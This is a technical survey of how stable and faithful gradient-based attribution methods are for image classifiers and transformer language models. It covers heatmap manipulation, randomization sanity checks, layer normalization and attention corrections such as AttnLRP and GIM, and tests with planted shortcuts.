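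‖h(x̃) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

where h is the heatmap, hᵗ is the heatmap they wanted, g is the network's output, and γ sets the penalty for changing that output. One altered photograph of a dog had the heatmap of a cat. They ran the search on 100 images for each of six methods, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, using the classifier VGG-16. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

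Both teams had to get around the fact that a ReLU's slope is constant on either side of zero, which gives such a search no direction to follow. They replaced ReLU during the search with softplus, a smooth approximation:

softplus(a) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βa))

As β increases, the function bends more sharply at zero and gets closer to ReLU. The altered images also worked on the original ReLU networks.

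### Why the heatmap can change while the output doesn't

The function max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute, shows how this happens.

| Input | Output | Plain gradient | IG from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 1.01 | 1 and 0 | 1.01 and 0 |
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1.01 |

The two inputs are almost identical and have the same output, but all the credit moves from one feature to the other.

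Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the inputs with the same output form a surface (with two features, a curve), and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For the maximum, the curve has a right-angled corner at (1.01, 1.01), and the two inputs in the table lie on either side of it. A smooth network has no corners, but its surface can still bend sharply. For softplus networks whose gradient doesn't get too close to zero, they prove that

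‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ βC × d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the greatest curvature of the surface near the two inputs p and q, and C depends on the network's weights. The distance d(p, q) is measured along the surface, so it can be much longer than the straight line between two similar images. The heatmap can therefore change a lot if the surface bends sharply or if this distance is large.

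Ghorbani and colleagues describe the same effect with second derivatives and add that having many features makes it worse. Take a model that applies one nonlinear function to a weighted sum of 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01. Raising every feature by 0.01 raises the sum by 1. This changes all the derivatives by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same and the heatmap isn't rearranged. The ranking can change only if the model has at least two competing units, as in the maximum. Heatmaps were harder to disturb for the small CIFAR-10 pictures than for ImageNet, as expected if more features make the effect worse, though the two datasets also had different networks.

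### Smoothing the network

The last part of the bound is proportional to β, so a smaller β lowers the bound. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore use the original network to make the prediction but compute the heatmap on a copy in which softplus with a small β replaces every ReLU. For a network that computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the gradient of the smoothed copy with β = 1 changes only slightly, from (0.5025, 0.4975) at (1.01, 1) to (0.4975, 0.5025) at (1, 1.01).

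In their tests, a β of about 1 worked well. Smoothing made the heatmaps of manipulated images look like the original explanations again, and it made heatmaps harder to manipulate even when the search targeted the smoothed version directly. For a single ReLU unit, they prove that the smoothed gradient equals the average gradient over inputs with a certain kind of random noise, an average that SmoothGrad approximates. Smoothing the network takes one forward and backward pass, while they say SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50.

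However, the heatmap now explains a different network. As β approaches zero, the slope of every softplus unit becomes constant, and the gradient becomes the same for every input. The heatmap would then be perfectly stable but contain no information about the particular prediction. Softplus also outputs a positive number when its input is zero. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this offset grows without limit as more softplus layers are stacked, and proposes a version that subtracts it.

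Developers can also train the network itself to have less curvature. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combined softplus units with penalties on large weights and large second derivatives. Under random changes to the image, the resulting network's gradient heatmaps varied much less than those of an ordinary ReLU network.

### A limit on how fast integrated gradients can change

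Lundstrom and colleagues prove that small changes to the input can cause only small changes in integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. Suppose the derivative for feature i is never larger than M in either direction, and the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. If feature i lies between a and b, and both inputs have the same baseline, then

|IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(y)| ≤ (M + (b − a)L/2) × ‖x − y‖

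A function with such a limit is Lipschitz continuous. For a feature between 0 and 1, with M = 2 and L = 10, the factor in brackets is 7. Moving the input by 0.01 then changes the score by at most 0.07.

The M in the formula accounts for the change in the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the other term accounts for the change in the average derivative. That term contains a half because the baseline is fixed, so the points on the path move only half as far as the input on average. The same argument for gradient × input has no half, which gives a factor of 12 in the example. This difference may be one reason why integrated gradients were harder to disturb, but the formulas give only upper limits and don't apply to a ReLU network like SqueezeNet.

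ReLU networks can lack a finite L because their slopes jump. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example |x₁ − x₂| with a baseline of (0, 0). The IG scores are −1 and 1.01 at (1, 1.01), and 1 and −0.99 at (1, 0.99), though the output is 0.01 at both points. The first score jumps by 2 no matter how close together the inputs are. Averaging over the path doesn't remove the jump, because the two paths run along opposite sides of the kink at x₁ = x₂ the whole way.

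BERT is smooth, so it has a finite L over any limited range of embeddings, but L may be so large that the guarantee is useless. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues measured stability directly in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, using the image classifier Inception and a BERT model they had fine-tuned on the film reviews of SST-2. They randomly shifted each number in the input by up to 0.02, five times per example, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The table shows this change averaged over ten examples for integrated gradients with and without the multiplier x − x′. Lower numbers mean greater stability.

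| Model | With the multiplier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.289 | 0.262 |
| BERT | 0.330 | 0.035 |

Removing the multiplier made little difference for images but made BERT's explanations almost ten times as stable. The two rows are hard to compare because a shift of 0.02 doesn't mean the same thing for a pixel as for a number in an embedding. Five random shifts are also a much weaker test than a search for the shift that changes the explanation most.

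A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced BERT's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the stability figure for IG with the multiplier stayed between 0.27 and 0.34. The explanations remained about as stable even after the network had lost nearly everything it had learned.

### Is the network or the method unstable?

Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are broken. The plain gradient correctly reports the slopes at the original image and at the altered one, they argue, and the slopes differ because the network itself is fragile. If so, the same method should give better results on a sturdier network. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks whose predictions are hard to change with small alterations to the image do have more interpretable saliency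 maps. (That is evidence of plausibility, though, not of faithfulness.)

This defence is convincing for the plain gradient, which is meant to describe slopes. It is less convincing for integrated gradients, which are meant to divide up the output, because the output doesn't jump. For the maximum, the Shapley values with a zero baseline are 0.51 and 0.50 at (1.01, 1), and 0.50 and 0.51 at (1, 1.01). They change gradually because they are calculated only from the network's outputs, which change gradually in a ReLU network. The credit in this network can therefore be divided in a stable way, and integrated gradients jump because they use derivatives.

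When a trivial edit to the input changes the scores a lot, a user can delete the affected features from both the original and the edited input and compare the effects on the model's output. If the effects differ, the model now depends on different features, and the change in scores may be correct. If they don't, the change more likely comes from the attribution method.

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

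In the experiment with random weights mentioned earlier, Adebayo and colleagues tested for the opposite fault, a heatmap that stays the same when the model changes. They randomized the layers cumulatively from the output toward the input, comparing each heatmap with the original, and also tried randomizing one layer at a time while leaving the others alone. A heatmap that stays the same can't depend much on what the network learned, so it can't help find faults in the model. They used Inception v3 and several small classifiers of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

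| Method | Effect of random weights on the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Clear change |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | Outline of the object remains, but signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains, but signs change |

In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The plain gradient's heatmaps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. Integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the shape of the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a heatmap for a genuine explanation.

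Some of these heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues use a one-layer network to explain why. The network slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's derivative depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the derivatives are all equal. Near an edge, a different set is on, so the edge is visible in the heatmap even if the weights are random.

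Passing the test is a low bar. A method that ignored the model and returned new random numbers every time would pass.

### How to measure whether two heatmaps are similar

The result for integrated gradients depends heavily on the measure of similarity, as Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in reply to an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). That version ignored the signs of the scores and found a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the heatmaps of trained and randomized digit classifiers.

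Pixels that match the baseline make these heatmaps look more alike, and about 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. If half the entries in two lists of random positive numbers are set to zero in the same places, the lists have a rank correlation above 0.8, which rises to about 0.98 when 80% are set to zero. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, randomizing the output layer alone lowered the correlation to about 0.4.

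Most of the remaining similarity came from multiplying by the input. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers, again ignoring the signs, gave a correlation of 0.42. With the signs included, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' scores fell to zero. Scaling each heatmap to its own largest and smallest values also hid the fact that the sum of the scores approached zero as the network lost its ability to recognize the digit.

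Sundararajan and Taly say that the experiment failed to show the method was untrustworthy, but they do not claim that it is trustworthy. The later version by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations with and without signs, and the two sides largely agree on the numbers.

The choice of similarity measure still matters for newer models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomization test to the heatmaps of HiT, a transformer image classifier. It reports low similarity after randomization, but the Pearson correlation was higher than the rank correlation.

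### Does the test depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that two heatmaps can be similar because both are right. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. If the untrained network's heatmap looks like the trained network's, the similarity may come from the image rather than the method.

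They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, and trained one network to recognize the shape and another to recognize the digit. In another, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its heatmaps, like the plain gradient's, highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from those of a random network.

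Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, which seems too strong. Their example heatmaps prove that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, but on the ordinary tasks it still hardly changed after the network had lost everything it had learned. That gives a user debugging an ordinary classifier reason to worry. Their work does show that failing the test on one dataset isn't enough to dismiss a method, and that tasks with a known correct answer are more informative.

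### Random weights in a text classifier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared how randomizing a model's weights changes explanations for images and text, again using Inception and BERT. For images, they measured the similarity between explanations before and after randomization with SSIM, an index that compares the visual structure of two pictures. Integrated gradients scored only about half as high without the multiplier as with it, so much of the remaining similarity came from the input. For BERT, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for explanations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was close to zero with or without the multiplier.

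Researchers have concluded that heatmaps respond more to random weights in text models than in image models, for two reasons. First, a token's embedding has no visible structure like the outline of a bird. Second, each token's 768 scores are added together, so positive and negative scores can cancel, which removes most of the multiplier's effect. If the second reason is right, the result may not hold for token scores based on the L2 norm, which removes the signs before adding.

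The comparison between images and text is weaker than it sounds because it uses a different measure for each. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues used signed rank correlation for both, the median was close to zero in each case, though individual results varied more for text. The scores lost their original order in both images and text. Image heatmaps still show a visible outline that can mislead viewers, and a list of token scores has no equivalent.

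### Misleading gradients in text models

A developer can also change a text model so that its gradients mislead while its predictions stay nearly the same. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined BERT classifiers with a small second network that barely affected the predictions but had very large gradients for irrelevant words. The combined model made the same prediction as the original for 99% of film reviews and for 98% of examples in a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

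One version was designed to draw attention to the first word of the text. The table shows how often that word got the highest score in film reviews.

| Method | Original model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Wang and colleagues call the first method "Gradient", but they multiply the gradient by the embedding and drop the sign. Explaining the loss instead of a logit protects against a function added to every logit, but it doesn't help here because they already computed the gradient of the loss.

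Integrated gradients are harder to manipulate because they depend on how much the output changes along the whole path. The rippled function from earlier, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), can have a slope of 11, but its IG score from 0 to 1 is within 0.001 of 1. Similarly, adding a network whose output is almost constant barely changes the total of the scores. It can still add large positive and negative scores that cancel, so manipulation remains possible. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original film-review model to have small gradients, the first word got the highest IG score 47.8% of the time. On the sentence-pair task, the same training raised that figure to only 5.6%.

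"Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable" describes a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians and relied heavily on gender. Adding a second network to the classifier hid this bias from the gradients but left the predictions almost unchanged. An auditor who looked only at gradients could have missed the bias. Deleting or swapping the gendered words and watching the prediction would be a better check, because it relies on the model's outputs instead of its gradients.

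## What layer normalization and attention do to gradient scores

A transformer's gradients can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the model. Layer normalization and attention stop gradient × input scores from adding up to the output. Layer normalization can also make integrated gradients miss nearly all of the change in output that they are supposed to divide among the inputs. Several research groups have responded by altering the backward pass.

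### Layer normalization ignores scale

In BERT, layer normalization takes one token's vector, subtracts the mean of its 768 numbers and divides by their spread:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

The small constant ε is 10⁻¹² in BERT. (A learned scale and shift follow, but they don't affect the argument.)

Take a vector of three numbers, (1, 4, 7). The mean is 4 and the variance is 6, so the normalized vector is (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Doubling the input to (2, 8, 14) doubles the mean and the spread, and the normalized vector stays the same. Now suppose that the model's output is the third normalized number, 1.22:

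| | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 4 | x₃ = 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.068 | −0.136 | 0.068 | |
| Gradient × input | 0.068 | −0.544 | 0.476 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0 instead of 1.22. Their sum is the rate at which the output changes when the whole vector grows in proportion, and here such growth changes nothing. (This is the proof of Euler's theorem again, with an output that stays the same where it previously doubled.)

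Ali and colleagues derive the exact relation when ε is not zero:

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ = ε/(ε + variance) × Σⱼ yⱼ × ∂F/∂yⱼ

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, one millionth of the total score passes back through layer normalization. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give the loss for these values as 99%, but the formula gives 99.9999%. FullGrad adds scores for the biases, but Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that FullGrad's scores also vanish across layer normalization as ε approaches zero.

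### Three places to take the gradient in BERT

BERT normalizes the sum of each token's word, position and segment embeddings before the first layer. The sum affects the output only through this normalization, so the formula applies to each token separately. If the variance of a token's summed embedding is 0.001, the factor is 10⁻⁹, so the token's dot-product score on this vector is almost zero, whatever the word is. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the scores that software returns would be mostly rounding error.

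The word embedding has the same derivatives as the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings, but its dot product with the gradient leaves out the last two. The three dot products add up to almost zero, so if "unwatchable" were a single token with a score of −0.3, its position and segment embeddings would together score about 0.3. Word scores can still differ, but they are not shares of the output. This may be one reason gradient × input had such low comprehensiveness on BERT in Enguehard's tests.

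| Vector scored | Gradient × input, added up per token | Integrated gradients from a zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | Cancels the score for position and segment | Position and segment stay in place, so the vector changes direction along the path |
| Sum before normalization | Almost zero for every token | Nearly all the change occurs right next to the baseline |
| Sum after normalization | No forced cancellation | No special problem at the baseline |

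Common software avoids the middle row. Hugging Face's BERT code lets users supply their own word embeddings, then adds the position and segment embeddings and normalizes, so gradients with respect to the supplied embeddings belong to the first row. A common recipe with Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, scores the output of BERT's whole embedding module, which belongs to the last row. The middle row is a risk mainly for people who write their own code to access values inside the module. But results from the first and last rows aren't interchangeable, and "the embeddings" in a study's description of what was scored could refer to either.

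Taking the L2 norm of the derivatives avoids the cancellation but introduces a different distortion. Layer normalization divides by a vector's spread, so halving the spread doubles the derivatives, all else being equal. If BERT's unimportant words have short vectors, as Sundararajan and colleagues would expect, the L2 norm of derivatives taken before normalization is inflated for those words, though the position and segment embeddings reduce the effect.

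### Integrated gradients from a zero vector

Suppose an analyst applies integrated gradients to the summed embeddings with a baseline of zeros. At the point α on the path, every token's vector is α times its full size, and normalization turns it into the full normalized vector multiplied by

α / √(α² + ε/variance)

With the same values of ε and the variance, this factor is already 0.95 at α = 0.0001. The output changes within the first few ten-thousandths of the path and stays almost constant after that. With 300 evenly spaced points, the first is at α = 0.0033, well past this change. If the output is proportional to the normalized vector, the sum is about 0.01% of the true difference. Using 1,000 points raises this to about 0.1%. Including the baseline as one of 300 points makes the total about 100 times too large, because the derivative is so high there.

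Mehri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of steps from a zero baseline, the sum of the scores across layer normalization approaches zero as ε approaches zero. The exact integral would still satisfy completeness. A completeness check would therefore detect the failure, because the scores would add up to almost zero.

This matters for reading older studies such as *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which used integrated gradients on text classifiers with zero vectors or masks as the baseline and 100 or 1,000 steps. With that many steps, zero vectors are workable at the word embedding but not at the sum. A mask baseline avoids the problem in both places because the path runs from one ordinary vector to another. The calculation doesn't fully apply to models such as Llama, which normalize a copy of each vector inside every layer and leave the original unnormalized.

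Published measurements are less direct. Ali and colleagues plotted gradient × input scores before and after a normalization layer and observed the collapse. For integrated gradients, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compared the scores for BERT with the effect of masking each token on its own, and found correlations of −0.05 on SST film reviews and 0.00 on IMDB. We would expect such correlations if the integral had collapsed, but a poor baseline or too few steps could also produce them.

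### Two routes through attention

A token affects an attention output through its value vector, which supplies part of the content, and through its key and query, which help set the attention weights.

Consider an attention head in which every vector is a single number. The query is 1, and the two tokens it attends to are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, each of which serves as its own key and value. The attention scores are 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. Gradient × input gives these scores:

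- x₁ gets 1.76 through its value and 0.42 through the weights, because a larger x₁ also attracts more attention.
- x₂ gets 0, because its value is 0.
- The query gets 0.42, all of it through the weights.

They add up to 2.60, which is 0.84 more than the output. Ali and colleagues show where the excess comes from:

total score of the inputs = total score of the outputs + 2 × Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂F/∂yⱼ

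q stands for the attention scores, x for the token vectors, and yⱼ for the output at position j. The covariance uses position j's attention weights as probabilities. In the example it is positive (0.42) because the token with the higher attention score also has the larger value. A negative covariance would make the total too small, so gradient × input can overstate some attention heads and understate others.

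Ali and colleagues state this result assuming that q and x both average zero. The assumption is unnecessary because each of the two terms in their general formula equals the covariance without it. But the formula leaves out the biases that BERT adds to its queries and keys.

### Flat spots in the softmax

The route through the weights can also go flat. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the derivative of the output with respect to one attention score as

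∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where s stands for the attention weights and gₖ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weight sₖ. This is near zero in two situations.

Attention is subject to ordinary saturation. With attention scores of 10 and 0, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and a small change to either score barely changes the weights. Yet lowering the first score to 0 would cut its weight to 0.5.

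The other is redundancy. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.5 each and carry the same information, while a third has a weight of 0 and carries something else. Suppressing one of the first two shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays the same unless both are suppressed. This resembles the earlier example of two words of praise, either of which is enough, except that here the softmax creates the redundancy. Edin and colleagues call this effect "attention self-repair". They searched for it among the most important attention weights in seven language models and found cases in every input, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

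### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues' remedy takes a few lines of code:

1. Run the model as usual.
2. In the backward pass, treat every attention weight as a fixed number, so that no derivative flows through the softmax.
3. Treat the denominator in every layer normalization as a fixed number too.
4. Compute gradient × input.

The prediction doesn't change. In the three-number example, the scores become −0.136, −0.544 and 1.905, which add up to 1.22, the correct output. In the attention example, x₁ gets 1.76 and the query gets 0, which also add up to the correct output.

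They tested this on seven text datasets and two datasets for graph transformers, which process molecules or patches of an image. For text, one test began with a sentence made up entirely of unknown tokens and restored the real ones from the highest score to the lowest. The measure is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher numbers are better:

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Hateful tweets |
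|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| Constant normalization | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Using both changes gave the best result on all nine datasets, and also in a second test that removed the lowest-scoring tokens first. Most of the improvement came from the change to layer normalization. Holding the attention weights constant without that change made the results on IMDB slightly worse.

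A short calculation suggests that holding the attention weights constant won't make BERT's gradient scores add up to anything useful unless the normalization is dealt with as well. In a BERT layer, normalization follows the attention step, so the total score just before normalization is almost zero. Constant weights make the attention step linear, and a linear step without biases passes that near-zero total on to the layer's input unchanged.

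The evidence is limited because the text models took only their tokenizer and embeddings from pretrained BERT, the SST-2 model reached just 81.3% accuracy, and the comparison didn't include integrated gradients. Ali and colleagues also applied the method to a publicly available DistilBERT review classifier, where names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed predictions toward positive and "castro" pushed them toward negative. They preferred this to inserting names into template sentences, which might be unnatural inputs for the model, so the finding depends on the scores being right.

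Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) provide a stronger check in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, because they used a task with a known correct answer. They fine-tuned BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share, then scored pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. With the constant-weights rules, the scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true pairs. Ordinary second derivatives multiplied by the inputs reached 0.62, less than the 0.67 from comparing the token embeddings.

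Vasileiou and Eberle also changed the rule for GELU, BERT's activation function, which breaks conservation too. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers left this step out. The usual fix replaces the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, as ε-LRP does. After these changes, the main remaining gap in Vasileiou and Eberle's totals came from the biases.

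In vision transformers, the benefit of treating parts of the model as constant depends on the method that uses the gradients. Mehri and colleagues hold the attention weights, the normalization and the activation function's gate constant. On a deletion test averaged over four image datasets, where higher is better, this raised the score of an extended version of FullGrad from 48.1 to 62.8, but that of gradient × input only from 37.0 to 38.1. On medical X-rays, the score for gradient × input fell from 25.5 to 21.6, although Mehri and colleagues claim that the correction helps universally.

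### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues object that constant attention weights leave the queries and keys without any scores. In their own method, AttnLRP, the backward pass goes through the softmax. It starts from the output's value and distributes it as follows:

1. Where attention weights multiply values, half the score goes to the weights and half to the values.
2. The softmax passes on what gradient × input would give its inputs. The rest stays with an implicit constant, because softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero.
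3. Where queries multiply keys, each gets half.
4. Layer normalization passes its score straight through, apart from subtracting the mean.

The attention example shows how far the three methods differ:

| Method | x₁ | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.18 | 0.42 | 2.60 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

AttnLRP assigns the remaining 0.67 to the softmax's constant term. Achtibat and colleagues count this as conserved, which is defensible, but the token scores a user sees won't add up to the model's output.

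Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They replaced tokens with zeros, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two curves:

| Method | IMDB reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 |
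| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

About half of AttnLRP's lead over constant weights came from its attention rules. The rest came from how it handles products in the feed-forward layers, and BERT's feed-forward layers have no such products. Twenty steps is also a small number for integrated gradients.

BERT gives a less clear answer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reports two measures for fine-tuned BERT classifiers. One is the correlation with the effect of masking each token alone, and the other is the gap between deleting the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring tokens first:

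| Method | SST: correlation, gap | IMDB: correlation, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05, 0.12 | 0.00, −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22, 0.83 | 0.25, 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52, 0.79 | 0.26, 6.75 |
| Masking each token alone | 1.00, 0.78 | 1.00, 3.14 |

The paper treats the correlation as the main test and concludes that passing scores through the softmax is a major source of error, especially in the middle and later layers. But both LRP methods had larger deletion gaps than the masking scores used as the reference. Disagreeing with those scores is therefore not clearly a fault, since masking one token at a time misses joint effects. Neither LRP method is clearly better on BERT, but both did far better than integrated gradients in this comparison.

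### Modified softmax gradients

Edin and colleagues keep the backward pass through the softmax but change its slope. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), combines three changes:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which means dividing the attention scores by 2 first. For scores of 10 and 0, the weights become 0.993 and 0.007, and their product, which sets the size of the derivative, grows about 146-fold.
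- It treats the normalization factor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do.
- It halves the derivative wherever two computed quantities multiply each other.

They explain the third change with an example in which a model multiplies an input of 3 by 4 to get a query of 12, and by 5 to get a key of 15. The product of the query and key is 180, and it would fall to 0 if the input were 0. But gradient × input gives the input a score of 360, because it counts the whole product twice, once through the query and once through the key.

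For classification tasks on modern language models, Edin and colleagues measured comprehensiveness. These are the results for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, with each change also removed in turn:

| Method | Yes-or-no questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| AttnLRP | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| GIM without constant normalization | 0.36 | 0.63 |
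| GIM without halving | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| GIM without the higher temperature | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Of the three ideas, the higher temperature is the newest and contributed least. For one of the Qwen models, removing it improved comprehensiveness on most of the datasets. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that it assumes a change to the input always affects all the competing attention scores, which may be false. Where only one score would change, the ordinary derivative is a better measure of the effect. Halving is also a rough correction, because a change may affect the query much more than the key.

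Other recent work extends these rules or makes them easier to apply. According to the abstract of *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions ignore the position embeddings, which violates conservation. In BERT, the position embeddings' share of the score is missing when an analyst holds the normalization constant but reports only the word embedding's share. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of basic operations that automatic differentiation already records, which avoids writing new rules for every architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses AttnLRP's modified gradients to find which variables influence one another in forecasting models.

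### What the modified rules lose

All these methods give up implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows this for AttnLRP with the product of 2, 3 and 4. The rule splits the output of 24 in half at each multiplication:

| Order of multiplication | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

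The effect also appeared in two small attention networks without softmax, trained on handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients satisfied the axiom by giving both networks identical scores, but those scores predicted the effect of deleting single pixels poorly, with a correlation of −0.37.

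Treating attention weights as constants has the same weakness in a simpler form. If a network computes x₁x₂ and the software holds x₁ constant, x₂ gets all the credit, whereas if it holds x₂ constant, x₁ does. In a transformer, the factor held constant is the one that the architecture labels a weight, and the other is labelled a value.

Holding the attention weights constant also violates sensitivity(a). In the attention example, lowering the query from 1 to 0 would equalize the weights and reduce the output from 1.76 to 1, yet the query scores 0. In a review, this method could miss a word that affects the prediction mainly by directing attention to other words. AttnLRP gives the query 0.10, still far below its actual effect of 0.76.

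A user who wants good deletion results on a transformer can reasonably accept these losses. They matter more when checking whether a model relies on a particular word, because a low score may mean only that the word affected the prediction through a path the method ignores.

### Can a transformer be additive?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, raise a more basic objection, which applies to every method that gives each token one score. People tend to read such scores as an additive model, in which removing a token with a score of 0.3 lowers the output by 0.3, whatever else the text contains. Leemann and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer without position embeddings cannot be an additive model, except in trivial cases:

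1. Give the model the text "good", then "good good", then "good good good".
2. Attention weights add up to 1, so the attention output is an average of the value vectors.
3. All the value vectors are the same, so the average is the same for all three texts, and so is the model's output.
4. An additive model would add the weight of "good" each time. The outputs can agree only if that weight is zero.

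The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to BERT as people normally use it, because the input always includes a classification marker and so never consists of one repeated token. If the marker and each copy of the word attract equal attention, the word's total share is 1/2 with one copy, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three, and a later layer could in principle work out the number of copies from that share. Position embeddings also distinguish the copies. An experiment gives better evidence about BERT. Leemann and colleagues gave a BERT model trained on IMDB two pieces of text separately and then joined together, and its log odds for the joined text were not the sum of its log odds for the two pieces.

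This doesn't refute completeness, which requires only that the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for one input and one baseline. Such scores always exist, even for a model that is far from additive, but they fail to predict the output for other subsets of the words. Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-n condition had already exposed this limit, and attention makes it hard to avoid because adding any word takes some weight away from the others.

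Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores instead of one: a value v, which is its effect on its own, and an importance s, which determines how much it counts next to other tokens. Their model, SLALOM, predicts the log odds as

Σᵢ softmax(s)ᵢ × vᵢ

Suppose "unwatchable" has a value of −3 and an importance of 2, and "plot" has 0 for both. "Unwatchable" alone gives −3, but "unwatchable plot" gives −2.64, because "plot" gets 12% of the weight. A single score for "plot" would have to be positive to account for this, and a reader might conclude that the model treats "plot" as praise. Separate scores for value and importance show that "plot" only dilutes the criticism.

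## Finding planted shortcuts in BERT classifiers

Attribution methods are hard to check because usually nobody knows which words a classifier relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues addressed this by planting artificial words in the training data that revealed the label. For BERT, the plain gradient ranked the planted words first almost every time, while gradient × input and integrated gradients often missed them. However, the plain gradient succeeded only with the right method of combining each token's 768 derivatives into one score.

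### From 768 derivatives to one score

Let g be a token's vector of derivatives and e its embedding. Four reductions are common:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, Σ|gⱼ|. (The mean absolute value gives the same ranking.)
- The L2 norm is the length of the vector, √(Σgⱼ²).
- The mean is Σgⱼ/768, with signs kept.
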